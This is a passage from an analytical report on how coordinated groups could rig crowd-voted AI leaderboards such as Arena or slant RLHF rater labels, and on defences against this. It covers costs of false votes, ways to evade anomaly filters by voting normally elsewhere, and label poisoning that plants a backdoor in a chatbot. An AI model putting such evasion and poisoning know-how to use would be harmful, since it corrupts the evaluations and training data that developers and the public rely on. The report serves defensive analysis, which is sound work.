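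The initial distortion follows the same arithmetic in markets and in vote-based ratings. In the market that Smart and colleagues simulated, the price error equals the manipulator's share of the money times the error in the manipulator's estimate. The 700 false votes all favor the model, a win rate of 100 percent, while its real win rate is 55 percent. They make up 3.4 percent of its 20,700 battles, so they raise its win rate by 3.4 percent of the 45-point difference, or about 1.5 points. But a manipulator who keeps trading on a false estimate should lose money to better-informed traders, and with it the power to move the price. False voters lose nothing by voting falsely, and their share of the votes falls only when other people vote.

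### Dilution instead of correction

New honest votes reflect the model's real win rate, so the false wins gradually become a smaller share of the total. If the model keeps winning 55 percent of its honest battles, the earlier formula for the gain gives these results:

| Honest wins | Honest battles | False gain remaining, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 20,000 | 10.7 |
| 22,000 | 40,000 | 5.4 |
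| 44,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 |
| 110,000 | 200,000 | 1.1 |

Each halving takes twice as many new battles as the one before. At a hypothetical rate of 200 battles a day, the first halving would take 100 days and the second 200. Getting down to 1.1 points would take about two and a half years. Models on Arena's text leaderboard averaged about 43,000 battles each by November 2026, so at least three-quarters of them must have had fewer than 200,000.

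On Manifold, traders removed a quarter of the distortion in a week. For honest votes to remove the same share here, the model's wins would have to grow by a third, which would take about 33 days at the invented rate. The exact comparison means little, but the incentives differ in kind. Traders can profit more from correcting a large pricing error than a small one, while voters have no extra reason to vote when a false gain is large.

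A model can also keep its new rank after losing much of its false gain. On 22 November 2026, only four points separated sixth place from tenth on the text leaderboard. If the tenth-placed model had the record in the example, 700 false wins would lift it past the sixth-placed model. It would stay at or above sixth until its honest wins reached about 30,000, as long as the other scores did not change.

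A group that wants to keep the full gain has to add about 64 false wins for every 1,000 honest ones, so the effort required is predictable. Dilution stops when a model no longer appears in battles, and Singh and colleagues found that most public models had nearly stopped appearing.

Showing voters the current result would not necessarily make them correct it. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias*, using a news site where users could see each comment's score. In an experiment covering 101,281 comments, they randomly gave some a single false up-vote or down-vote. According to MIT News, the next viewer was 32 percent more likely to up-vote a comment with a false up-vote, and its final rating was 25 percent higher on average. Aral writes in MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings* that this bias persisted over five months. False down-votes had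 no such lasting effect, because other users responded with extra up-votes.

The effect appeared for politics, culture and business but not for economics or IT, so it may not carry over to judgements of AI answers. If it does, Arena's hidden names help by preventing voters from favouring a model because of its rank, although they also prevent voters from targeting a model with an inflated score. The 700 false votes should therefore not attract more votes in the same direction, except from people who recognise the model.

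### Frozen training data

Honest labels can dilute false ones in a model's training data only if they arrive before the developer finalizes that data and starts training. Suppose a group supplies 2,900 of the 10,000 labels on one subject and always votes against an answer that 70 percent of honest raters prefer. That answer then gets just under half the labels. If the developer collects another 10,000 honest labels before training, the answer's share rises to about 60 percent.

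The developer can retrain the model or withdraw it, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but only after someone notices the fault. Later versions may improve if the developer adds new honest data, but they may not if it reuses the old labels for subjects where it collects few new ones, or if the same group keeps contributing.

Public copies of leaderboard data raise the same problem. If Arena deleted false votes from its live scores, those votes would remain in any copy someone had already downloaded for training. Fleisig and colleagues point out that skewed prompts can spread similarly. If a group fills a leaderboard with prompts that suit one model, and researchers later reuse those prompts to test new models, the tests will favour models similar to that one.

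### Carrying over the market conditions

In Rasooly and Rozzi's Manifold experiment, prices recovered faster in markets with more traders, more recent trading or a separate forecast. Each condition has a rough counterpart on a leaderboard.

Rasooly and Rozzi found a 37 percent correction after a week in the quarter of markets with the most traders, compared with 25 percent across all markets. The nearest equivalent on a leaderboard is the number of honest votes. The more honest votes there are, the less effect a given number of false votes has, whether the honest votes arrive before or after the attack.

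The analogy fails when one person controls many accounts. Splitting $100 among a thousand trading accounts does not give a manipulator more money to move the price, but a thousand Arena accounts would add 3,500 votes if each cast 3.5, the average in the record used for *Exploring and Mitigating*. A high vote count is therefore reassuring only if the votes come from many independent people.

Recent trading made the clearest difference on Manifold, and its closest counterpart on Arena is new battles. Arena chooses which models appear in them and shows the best ones more often, so false gains near the top should fade sooner than those in the middle of the table, where Min and colleagues' attack worked best. But new battles also give the coordinated group more chances to vote. Traders can respond directly to a false price, whereas new votes only dilute a false score to the extent that they are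 honest.

Other AI benchmarks could provide an independent estimate, as Metaculus forecasts did on Manifold. LiveBench is one candidate. Its coding score combines writing code and completing it, and its questions are regularly rewritten so that models can't just memorise the answers.

A trader can use a separate forecast to bet against a false price, but a voter can't use a benchmark to correct a leaderboard. At best, a mismatch between the benchmark and the leaderboard might prompt Arena to investigate or make readers cautious. It would be weak evidence of rigging, because a model can write better code without writing answers that people prefer. The distortion may also be too small to notice. In the example, 700 false votes change the model's win rate by 1.5 percentage points, and differences in what two benchmarks measure could easily have a larger effect.

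### Bets can reward distortion or exposure

Traders in prediction markets on AI models can correct the price of a bet on the leaderboard, but not the leaderboard itself, so it still lacks arbitrage. If they expect rigging to succeed, the profitable bet is on the rigged result, because the contract will pay on that result.

A bet also gives its holder a reason to cast false votes, as in Chakraborty and Das's model of two traders who vote on the outcome. But if one of them is very unlikely to trade and votes honestly when not trading, the other does best by predicting that vote, and the price stays informative. By analogy, a few bettors with one vote each would do little harm on Arena, but a bettor who controls enough accounts to change the result would be a danger.

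According to Struct, which lists prediction-market contracts, one contract that ran to 30 June 2026 paid if a company had the highest Arena score "for any amount of time" before the deadline, even if it was tied for first. Under those terms, a payout would stand even if later votes diluted the effect of manipulated ones. The contract had 466 traders and $220,000 in volume.

Bettors on the honest side have a reason to expose rigging. In Castle's example, false votes raise an underdog's chance from 20 to 70 percent. If traders notice, the favourite's contract should fall from about 80 cents to 30. Someone with proof could buy it at 30 cents, show the proof to Arena and make 50 cents per contract if Arena removes the votes.

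But if that person spotted the rigging before other traders did, they could make the same money by buying the underdog at 20 cents, when the contract was really worth 70, and keeping quiet. They would not need proof, or need Arena to act before the deadline. Bettors who already hold the favourite and can't easily sell have the strongest reason to speak up, but even they would struggle to prove anything, because outsiders can't see which Arena votes came from the same account. In the Bitcoin case, by contrast, Dai and colleagues could trace profits to particular Polymarket accounts.

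Some bets on AI models don't depend on votes, so false votes on Arena can't affect them. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) describes one such bet, a Kalshi contract on which company will lead LiveBench's coding table at 10 a.m. Eastern on 31 December 2026. Later revisions to the table don't count, though, so an error could still decide who gets paid.

### Paying for checks

Nobody profits from correcting votes, so a platform could pay someone to check them. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) studies a simple audit. The organiser compares a random share of a rater's judgements with those of a trusted evaluator, pays the rater for agreement, and pays a fixed amount for the remaining judgements. A rater who wants to earn the most should then judge carefully, whatever other raters do.

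Suppose a rater values the effort of judging carefully at 10 cents, and that effort raises the chance of agreeing with a trusted evaluator from 50 to 80 percent. If the organiser checks one judgement in 20, the bonus for agreement must be at least $6.67 to make the effort worthwhile. These figures are invented, but they show why occasional checks need large rewards. The rewards also depend on the evaluator's taste, so a sincere rater with different preferences would earn less.

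The amount of auditing need not grow with the number of raters. Steinhardt et al. (2016) prove this in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* for the task of picking out high-quality items when some raters may be malicious. Halving the share of bad items that slip through takes about four times as much checking by the organiser and about 16 times as many ratings from each rater. Paid raters might provide that many, but Arena visitors who cast three or four votes each provide too few for this approach.

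Auditing a score by collecting new judgements also requires a large sample. A trusted panel would need about 4,300 comparisons, roughly six times the number of votes the group cast, just to make the expected 1.5-point change in win rate twice the panel's standard error. The panel would also have to share the honest voters' tastes and see the same mix of prompts. Auditing suspicious accounts therefore seems more efficient than judging a model's answers again.

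### Bounties for false votes

A bounty would come closer to arbitrage because people would profit from finding false votes. We can only infer whether it would work on a leaderboard. People looking for false votes would need account records that Arena keeps private, and Arena would have to confirm that the votes were coordinated. Without that confirmation, a company could claim rewards by reporting honest voters who dislike its models.

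The size of the bounty also matters. If Arena paid $5 for each false vote reported and casting one cost $1, people could profit by casting false votes and then reporting them. A fixed reward for exposing a whole campaign, or for finding a way past the platform's defences, would make this less profitable. Arena would still have to refuse to pay anyone connected with the accounts that cast the votes.

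### Paying raters for agreement

Peer prediction pays people according to how their reports compare with other people's, so it does not need a known right answer. In *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, Jurca and Faltings (2009) give the example of Alice, who rates a plumber. She earns $1.54 for a good report or $2.62 for a bad one, but only if another customer's report matches hers. If the other customer is honest, telling the truth earns her $1 more than lying, whether the work was good or bad.

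A customer who is paid for reports can expect about $1.41 if everyone is honest. If all the customers agree to report bad work every time, each gets $2.62. Jurca and Faltings reduce this incentive to collude by comparing each report with at least four others and paying more when all but one match than when they all do. They note that no scheme can resist collusion if one actor controls every account.

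In *Carrot and Stick*, Chen, Feng and Yu (2024) adapt the idea to pairwise comparisons and name RLHF as a use. If Alice prefers answer A to answer B, and people broadly agree about quality, then a second rater comparing C with B becomes more likely to prefer C, and a third rater comparing C with A becomes less likely to prefer C. Alice gets a bonus if she and the second rater both choose the first answer in their pairs or both choose the second, and a penalty if she and the third rater do. If the bonus and penalty are two units of money each, and she expects her honest choice to have a 60 percent chance of matching the second rater's and a 40 percent chance of matching the third's, honesty earns her 0.4 units on average, while reversing her choice would lose her 0.4.

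Raters gain nothing on average if they all always pick the first answer. In tests on people's sushi and music preferences, honest reports earned more than false ones, even though the data did not fully fit the theory. But the theory assumes that raters share a broad sense of quality. A rater who knows that their taste is unusual may expect others to disagree, and could earn more by hiding it.

The scheme can also fail when raters coordinate. Chen and colleagues prove that raters earn at least as much by being honest as they would in any other stable outcome in which all raters follow the same strategy, but this proof doesn't cover a small group with its own plan. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (2026) describes a scheme for full rankings with a similar limit. Its strongest guarantee holds only if participants can't coordinate on an outside labelling of the items, such as alphabetical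 order.

 

Gao and colleagues prove more broadly that no scheme of the general kind they study, which relies only on raters' reports, can guarantee that honest judgement always earns raters the highest reward. Raters can often agree on something easy to see, such as an essay's length, without judging its quality. Raters of chatbot answers could likewise agree to favour the longer one, and a model trained on their labels would learn to write longer answers.

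The experimental evidence is mixed. Gao and colleagues cite three studies in which people reported truthfully and one in which they colluded. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes the study that found collusion. Online workers played repeatedly and could see what each combination of reports would earn. They soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and they were less honest than people who had no incentive to be truthful.

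The way people value money can also weaken the incentives. A rater who must stay above a minimum score to keep a job cares more about falling below it than about the average score. Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) found in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* that no existing scheme naturally guaranteed honesty for such people without strong assumptions. They propose one that does when each report has only two possible values, as in a pairwise choice without ties.

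Peer prediction might still reduce the expert checking needed to keep ordinary raters careful. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) proposes a way to measure this on a scale from 0, equivalent to no checking, to 1, equivalent to checking every task. But Gao and colleagues show that, for the schemes they examined, expert checks alone can secure honesty with less checking than expert checks combined with peer prediction.

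A coordinated minority poses a harder problem because its members may care more about the result than the payment. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) notes that peer-prediction models assume people benefit only from the payment, not from how anyone uses their reports. Schoenebeck, Yu and Zhang (2021), in *Information Elicitation from Rowdy Crowds*, drop this assumption for some participants, who may collude and ignore the payments. Their main guarantee requires such people to make up no more than about one in 900 participants, or two in a pool of 2,000. The guarantee protects only the other raters' incentives to be honest and does not remove the group's labels.

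That limit comes from their statistical method, and a better one could raise it. *Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) gives a looser condition for people who submit programs that sort items into two classes. If the best possible program gets 10 percent of each class wrong and honest participants' programs get 30 percent wrong, the scheme tolerates adversaries making up as much as a third of participants. If the honest programs get 45 percent wrong, the limit falls to a ninth. By analogy, peer prediction should be least robust on close comparisons, where honest raters often disagree.

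A payment can deter a bettor only if it exceeds the profit from lying. In Castle's example, a bettor could justify spending up to $25,000 on 700 false votes, or about $36 per vote. An open platform can't fine its visitors, so it would have to pay at least that much for each honest vote. It also can't tell in advance who has placed a bet, so it would have to offer everyone the same rate. For the 20,000 honest battles in the example, that would cost more than $700,000.

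## Defences for crowd-voted leaderboards

Honest voters have no reason to undo false votes, so the platform has to make those votes cost more than they are worth, or find and remove them. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* gives a formula for what an attack costs:

total cost = ⌈N/m⌉ × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of recognising the target

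N is the number of actions the attack takes, counted as either votes or battles opened, and m is the number of actions one account can take before the platform stops it. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole account.

The last term is the one-time cost of collecting sample answers from about 30 models, which an attacker needs to tell the target's answers from those of other models. The researchers estimate the fees at no more than $2.20 per prompt, or $440 for the 200 prompts they used. Without defences, one account can do everything and each action is almost free, so the whole attack costs about $440 plus the attacker's time. A platform can do little to change that $440, so most defences raise the price of accounts or actions.

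### Accounts and limits

In the simulation described earlier, moving a model from second place to first took 696 votes and 45,000 opened battles. Suppose each account costs the attacker $1 and the platform's limits count every battle opened. The price and the limits in this table are assumptions, since the researchers give neither.

| Controls | Accounts needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $440 |
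| Login, no limit | 1 | $441 |
| Login, 20 battles a day, attack finished in one day | 2,250 | $2,690 |
| Login, 20 battles a day, attack spread over 30 days | 75 | $515 |
| Login, 4 battles per account in total | 11,250 | $11,690 |

Requiring a login adds one dollar to the cost of an attack, because a single account can still open all 45,000 battles. A daily limit without a login is also weak, since an attacker can return as a new visitor. Together they multiply the cost by six for an attacker in a hurry, but the daily limit hardly affects one who can wait, and someone betting on a monthly market may have 30 days.

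Even a total limit of four battles leaves the cost below the $25,000 that the bettor in Castle's example could justify spending. If also requiring a phone number raised the price of an account to $5 (another assumption), the total would be about $56,700. For a new model that needs only about 3,500 opened battles, as in the earlier example, the total in the last row would fall to about $1,300.

Strict limits also affect honest users. *Exploring and Mitigating* suggests basing the limit on how much honest people use the site, for example at the median, but up to half of them would reach it. Losing their votes would help the attacker, because halving the honest votes a new model receives would also halve the false votes needed to shift its ranking. Arena has rate limits but still invites visitors, in its FAQ, to submit as many prompts and votes as they like.

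Most honest users could log in for free with an email or social media account they already have. But people can behave differently when they are not anonymous, so a login may change what they ask, and a different mix of prompts can change the ranking. Under its old policy, LMArena planned only an optional login, which would deter attackers only if votes cast without logging in counted for less or not at all.

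### The price of each battle

A CAPTCHA is a puzzle meant to be hard for software. Attackers can pay services to solve CAPTCHAs, so each one adds to the cost of an attack. At an assumed 0.2 cents per puzzle, 45,000 puzzles would cost $90. If the site showed a puzzle only before each vote, the 696 votes would cost about $1.40. Both amounts are small, so CAPTCHAs mainly stop crude programs, and honest visitors have to solve them too.

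*Exploring and Mitigating* reports that by January 2025 Arena had bot protection, rate limits and a way of detecting malicious users, and was adding a login and another bot check. Zhao and colleagues' program got past the bot checks in October 2024.

Discounting repeated prompts could make an attack far more expensive. If only new prompts counted, the attacker would have to collect new sample answers for every battle, at about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 over 45,000 battles. The rule would have to cover battles that end without a vote. If it applied only to prompts attached to votes, the attacker could reuse a prompt until the target model appeared, and would need only 696 new prompts, costing about $1,500.

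These figures also assume that the attacker has to start again with each prompt. Min and colleagues found that their recognition method still worked on prompts it had not been trained on, which would remove most of the cost. A company that can easily recognise its own model's answers might avoid that cost entirely.

A strict rule against repeated prompts would discard honest users' votes, because many people type the same greeting or test question. Arena uses a milder version that keeps some of the votes on each of the most common prompts. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena tightened its limits on the top 0.5 percent of prompts in July 2025, which removes about 10 percent of all votes. A separate filter for prompts that ask models to identify themselves catches less than 4 percent.

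The simulated attacker voted in only 1.5 percent of the battles it opened. Fleisig and colleagues recommend that platforms stop users from viewing many battles without voting. If Arena required a vote in at least a quarter of battles, this attacker would have to cast 11,250 votes, giving Arena much more behaviour to examine.

Min and colleagues tested a related rule that suspends anyone who makes the same choice, including not voting, many battles in a row. It cut the target's gain by 80 percent, even when suspension required 100 identical choices in a row. Neither rule stops an attacker who votes in every battle and varies the choices. Both rules could also shut out visitors who come for free answers and rarely vote.

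### Detecting false voters

A platform can also look for accounts whose votes are unlikely to be honest. The test in *Exploring and Mitigating* starts from past votes, which show how often honest users choose each model. For a voter who has made the choices x₁ to xₙ, it calculates

T = −2 ln(P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ))

where P is the probability that an honest voter would make that choice. The less likely the choices, the higher T is. The platform then simulates many honest voters and flags the real one if fewer than 1 percent of them have a T at least as high.

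In a simplified example, the public prefers one model to the other by 75 percent to 25 in every battle a voter sees. Someone who picks the less popular model in seven battles out of ten gets flagged, because only about 0.35 percent of honest voters would do so at least that often. Someone who clicks at random typically picks it in five out of ten, and about 8 percent of honest voters would pick it at least that often, so the platform would need more votes to catch the random clicker.

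Three votes are never enough in this example, because honest voters go against a 75 percent majority three times in a row 1.6 percent of the time, which is above the threshold. The average user in Arena's record cast 3.5 votes, so many accounts leave too little evidence to test, and strict vote limits reduce that evidence further. The test is also weakest near the top of the leaderboard, where opinion is so evenly divided that neither choice is surprising.

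A 1 percent error level could flag as many as 4,800 honest people among the 477,322 users in that record. *3D Arena* (2025) describes a platform where people compare AI-generated 3D objects. The platform requires a login and uses a much stricter threshold of 0.001 percent. It flagged 31 of 8,096 accounts, whereas chance alone should produce less than one. Some of the 31 may have had unusual taste. The strict threshold also lets more manipulators through, since a voter would have to go against a 75 percent majority nine times in a row to be flagged.

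A manipulator can pass the test by voting as the public would in every battle without the target. The manipulator can predict how people usually vote from the published scores, and the target appears in so few battles that nearly all the account's votes look ordinary. In *Exploring and Mitigating*, simulated attackers who did this easily avoided detection. Min and colleagues found the same weakness. When their attacker cast about 20 percent of votes normally instead of manipulating every vote, the detection rate fell to 20 percent, while the target lost less than 15 percent of its gain in rank.

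Another defence tested was to discard individual votes that went against a strong favourite. Removing every win by a model with less than a 30 percent chance of winning cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But this filter would badly distort an honest ranking. A model that really beat another 75 percent of the time would appear unbeaten against it, because the filter would delete all its losses to that model.

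A gentler approach is to estimate how reliable each voter is and give unreliable voters less weight. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (2026) proposes learning workers' reliability and the scores together from pairwise comparisons. Such methods should work better in a rater pool, where each person may label hundreds of pairs, than on a site where most visitors vote only a few times. A voter who agrees with the public about every model except the target could fool them, because that voter would look highly reliable.

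Arena began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns in September 2025. In its changelog, Arena describes these users as people who vote arbitrarily, and does not mention coordinated groups. In January 2026, it started applying its filters more consistently, which changed the rankings only slightly. This could mean that few bad votes were left to remove, or that the filters miss them.

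### Publishing altered scores

Manipulators can copy public opinion because the platform publishes it, so *Exploring and Mitigating* proposes adding random noise to the published scores and keeping the true ones private. Anyone who copies the published scores will vote differently from honest users, in a way the platform can predict. For each account, the platform compares how probable the votes are under the altered scores and under the true ones. If the votes are much more probable under the altered scores, the voter was probably copying. In the researchers' tests, more noise improved detection but moved models further from their true ranks.

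Adding noise to the scores to catch voters who copy them looks like a poor trade-off when scores are close. If two models are equal and the noise separates them by 50 points, a voter who copies the altered scores will choose the higher one 57 percent of the time instead of 50. Even if every battle had an error of that size, the platform would need about 640 votes from an account to catch nine copiers in ten while flagging 1 percent of honest voters. That much noise would also reorder the top of Arena's text leaderboard, where ten places can fall within 14 points.

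It would also change who wins bets that settle on the published scores. And the platform could no longer release its full voting data, because anyone could use them to calculate the true scores.

### Real people voting to a plan

All these defences are weak against a large group of real people who follow a plan and stay within the limits. *Exploring and Mitigating* accepts that an attacker with enough money could hire such a group. At an assumed two minutes per battle and $10 an hour, 45,000 battles would take 1,500 hours and cost $15,000, less than Castle's bettor could justify spending.

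Limiting each person to 20 battles would make manipulating the leaderboard harder, because the attacker would need 2,250 people, and that many are unlikely to keep a secret. A reward for exposing the campaign would make secrecy even less likely.

Raising a new model's score takes far fewer people. With the same limit of 20 battles per person, 175 people could open 3,500 battles, and a large AI company could find that many people on its staff. Nine people could supply the 35 false wins that would lift a newly listed model by about 10.7 points. Each would cast about four votes for the model and vote honestly in 16 other battles. No test of voting patterns could distinguish them from fans of the model.

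### What a platform could publish

A platform that can't rule out false votes could still publish how many a result would withstand. Khosravi and Huo (2026) propose in *Certified Corruption Budgets* that this number accompany each claim that one model is better than another.

Their method imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on model A in each of its battles with model B. With one possible bet size, every win multiplies the money by 1.1 and every loss multiplies it by 0.9. If A were no better than B and all the votes were honest, the gambler would have at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. A forged win can multiply the money by only 1.1, so the method counts how many it would take to explain everything above 20:

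tolerance = ln(money/20) / ln(1.1), rounded down

If A wins 1,200 of 2,000 battles, the gambler ends up with about 12 trillion units, and the tolerance is 284 forged votes. Removing 400 wins would produce a tie, but the tolerance is lower because luck may explain part of the lead. If an attacker can change existing votes as well as add new ones, each false vote can do more damage, and the tolerance falls to 134.

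If A won only 52 percent of the battles, a lead of about 14 rating points, 2,000 battles would not be enough to certify that it was better. Even with the best bet size and no allowance for false votes, certifying the lead would take about 3,700 battles between these two models. The full method combines 14 bet sizes, so the platform does not have to guess the best one.

Using about 1.8 million real Arena votes, Khosravi and Huo found that the order of clearly separated models could withstand about 2,000 forged votes. But when they made claims about all pairs at once, they could not certify that a version of GPT-4o was better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They also showed that a few hundred rigged votes could make ordinary confidence intervals support a false order. Their own guarantee holds even if attackers see every published tolerance and can cast any number of votes.

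A sensitivity audit searches for a small change to the votes that would change the ranking. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) ran one on 57,477 Arena votes in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*. Reversing three votes, deleting five or adding nine was enough to change first place. Across their datasets, making the new order hold beyond the margin of error took 13 times as many changes on average.

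Such a search can find a small set of votes that works, but it can't prove that no smaller set exists, and Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions in a dataset of the same size. An audit therefore gives a number of votes large enough to reverse an order, while a certificate gives a number probably too small to have created it, and readers would learn more from seeing both.

Attackers can use the same audits to choose which votes to cast. Oyarhoseini and colleagues promoted chosen models with fewer votes than Min and colleagues' attack needed. But anyone with the voting data can already do this, and Huang and colleagues ran their check on about 50,000 votes in under three minutes on a personal computer. Publishing the number for each lead would therefore help readers more than attackers, as long as the platform did not also list the most influential votes.

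Arena now promises less voting data than it used to. In its old policy, LMArena said it would share all the votes behind the public leaderboard from July 2025, so others could reproduce it. In its April 2026 policy, Arena promises only "a fraction of the data", though it still says anyone can audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can use the published code and part of the votes to check how Arena calculates scores, but they can't check whether the published scores are correct.

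Arena could also publish how many votes it removes and why. Its changelog gives approximate shares for repeated prompts and for prompts that ask about a model's identity, but no figure for anomalous voters. Each kind of disclosure could also help an attacker:

| What the platform publishes | What outsiders could check | What an attacker might learn |
|---|---|---|
| All counted votes | Whether the scores follow from the votes | Which votes would change a rank most |
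| Votes grouped by anonymous voter | Whether groups of accounts vote alike | Which of the attacker's accounts the filters missed |
| Number of votes removed, by reason | How much the filters do | Whether the platform has noticed a large campaign |
| Number of false votes each lead can withstand | How far to trust a lead | Which leads are easiest to overturn |

The platform could reduce the risks in the middle two rows by delaying publication by a few months and rounding the counts. A bettor with a deadline would then learn too late which accounts had survived. Votes grouped by voter also threaten privacy, because a person's prompts and habits can identify them. The platform could show those records only to outside auditors who agree to keep them confidential. It could publish the tolerances at once, since their guarantee does not depend on secrecy.

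## Defences for rater pools and preference training

Unlike an open leaderboard, a developer that pays its raters can find out who they are, decide which answers each of them sees, and leave suspect labels out of training. Most of these controls work better against careless raters than against a coordinated group.

### Choosing the raters

Identity checks stop one person from holding several rater accounts, but they don't stop real people from coordinating. Even honest raters may not be fully independent. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could slant raters' labels. If so, because raters often work for contractors, one contractor could unintentionally slant the labels of hundreds of raters at once.

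Developers can also screen candidate raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a 2022 project that trained its models with RLHF. OpenAI tended to reject candidates who agreed with its researchers less than 75 percent of the time, and it also scored candidates' written answers to sensitive prompts. The researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the models to their own preferences. This screening removes careless raters and those with different tastes, but someone who plans to slant labels later can pass the screening by agreeing with the researchers at first.

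An example from 2022 is weak evidence of what developers do now. To assess a current pool, an outsider would need to know how many raters it has, the largest share of labels from any one rater, who wrote the prompts, how many people judged each pair and how many labels the developer removed. OpenAI has confirmed that users' clicks helped train GPT-4o, but the risk from a coordinated group also depends on how much of that feedback one account could supply.

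### Deciding who judges what

Random assignment limits a group's influence even if the developer doesn't know the group exists. Suppose a group makes up a share c of the pool, and the developer draws three raters at random for each pair of answers and keeps the majority's choice. The chance that the group holds at least two of the three places is

3c²(1 − c) + c³

If c is 5 percent, the group controls about 0.7 percent of pairs. With five raters per pair, it would control about 0.1 percent.

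The figure rises quickly if raters can choose their own work. Suppose the group is still 5 percent of the pool, and honest raters spend 1 percent of their time on the subject it wants to slant:

| Time that group members spend on the subject | Group's share of labels on it | Pairs on which the group has a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 10% | 34% | 27% |
| 50% | 72% | 81% |
| 100% | 84% | 93% |

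A group doesn't always need two of the three raters on a pair, because one member can outvote an honest rater if the other honest rater happens to agree with the member. If honest raters split 70 to 30, a majority of three picks the more popular answer 78.4 percent of the time without the group and 73.9 percent with it, a drop of 4.5 points. With one rater per pair, the drop would be 3.5 points. Where honest raters split 95 to 5, using three raters instead of one cuts the drop from 4.75 points to 1.9. Using three raters therefore removes much of the group's influence on clear cases, but not on close ones. It also triples the cost of each pair and doesn't change the share of labels the group needs to reverse a 70–30 preference, which is about 29 percent.

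Another safeguard is to separate the people who write prompts from those who judge the answers. Rando and Tramèr suggest this but did not test it. They note that Anthropic had not tried it because the company got good results with one person doing both jobs.

Having random raters judge the answers, instead of the people who wrote the prompts, would limit how many false labels a coordinated group could add to its own prompts. A group that did 5 percent of the work on Anthropic's harmlessness data would write about 2,100 of the 42,500 prompts. If its members also judged the answers, they could label all 2,100 falsely, which was enough to put a backdoor into the finished chatbot in Rando and Tramèr's experiments. If random raters judged them, the group would label only about 106, and honest labels on its prompts would outnumber false ones by 19 to 1. The group could still skew the mix of subjects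 the prompts cover.

Capping each rater's share of the labels prevents a few busy people from supplying much of the data. If nobody may supply more than 0.1 percent, a group needs at least 50 people to supply 5 percent. Capping each rater's share of the labels on a single subject helps more against a targeted campaign. In the earlier example, six raters who chose their own work could reverse a 70–30 preference on a subject with 10,000 labels. With a 1 percent cap on that subject, it would take 29. Both caps depend on identity checks, since a group could otherwise open more accounts.

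### Questions with known answers

A developer can mix in questions whose answers it already knows and drop raters who get too many wrong. Careless raters can be common enough to make this worthwhile. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which tested whether people and AI models can tell if "they" is singular or plural, the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of 41 crowdworkers. They still paid all 41, so the cost per 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33, compared with $68.75 for local students.

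Known-answer questions are much less likely to expose a group that misreports on only one subject. Suppose each rater labels 500 pairs, including 25 known-answer questions spread evenly over 100 subjects. A group member has a 78 percent chance of never seeing one on the targeted subject. A single wrong answer would not stand out either, because an honest rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets two or three of the 25 wrong. Asking ten such questions on every subject would take 1,000 questions per rater, twice the rater's workload. There may also be no right answer to check against on matters of taste.

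Grouping the results by subject works better. In this example, the 2,000 raters would together answer about 500 known-answer questions on each subject. If honest raters get 10 percent wrong, a group making up 5 percent of the pool that always answers falsely on one subject would raise that subject's error rate to 14.5 percent, more than three standard errors above normal. The developer would know which subject to investigate but not which raters, and badly written questions could cause the same increase.

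Agreement statistics also miss a narrow campaign if the developer calculates only one overall figure for each rater. When opinion splits 70 to 30, two honest raters agree 58 percent of the time. If a group member votes against the majority on 1 percent of pairs and votes honestly on the rest, that member's agreement with honest raters falls to 57.7 percent. Over 500 pairs, chance alone typically moves the figure by about two points, which is much more than this drop.

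### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer can give more weight to reliable raters instead of dropping unreliable ones. A standard method, from a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, estimates the true answers and each rater's error rates together, as *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* (2018) explains. The calculation can start with the majority's answers and measure how often each rater disagrees with them. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who made fewer errors, and repeats both steps until the results settle.

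In the simplest version for two-way choices, a rater who is right with probability a gets the weight ln(a/(1 − a)). A rater who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60 percent of the time gets 0.4, so one 90 percent rater can outvote five 60 percent raters.

The method assumes that each item has a true answer, so it counts sincere minority tastes as errors. It also assumes that raters err independently, so if three colluders give the same wrong answer, it treats their agreement as strong evidence that they are right.

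*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) simulated 60 raters and 5,000 items, with colluders who gave the same wrong answer on half the items. When the colluders answered the other half perfectly, the Dawid–Skene method's accuracy fell quickly to about 50 percent as their numbers grew. A simple majority vote declined more slowly, probably because it did not give the colluders more weight for their correct answers. When the colluders made ordinary mistakes on the other half, the Dawid–Skene method remained accurate until they made up about 20 percent of raters, then did worse than a majority vote.

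*RobustFed* (2021) cites a more favourable result, that methods based on probability models or neural networks were generally more robust to attack when raters chose between two options. The best method therefore seems to depend on how the attackers behave.

Ratings on a numerical scale have a similar weakness. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked a method that gives raters more weight the closer they are to the consensus. A group that shifts the consensus towards its own ratings gains weight, which lets it shift the consensus further. In a dataset where 38 workers had rated the sentiment of 700 documents, the error rose substantially when 10 percent of workers were malicious. The strongest version of the attack assumed that the malicious workers knew everyone else's ratings, which paid raters usually would not know.

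Fang and colleagues propose a defence that divides the raters of each item into small groups, takes a weighted average within each group, and uses the median of those averages. If ten raters form five pairs, two malicious raters can corrupt at most two of the five averages, so the median stays within the range of the honest averages. They report that this defence, and another that removes suspiciously influential raters, substantially reduced the error.

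### Raters who agree too often

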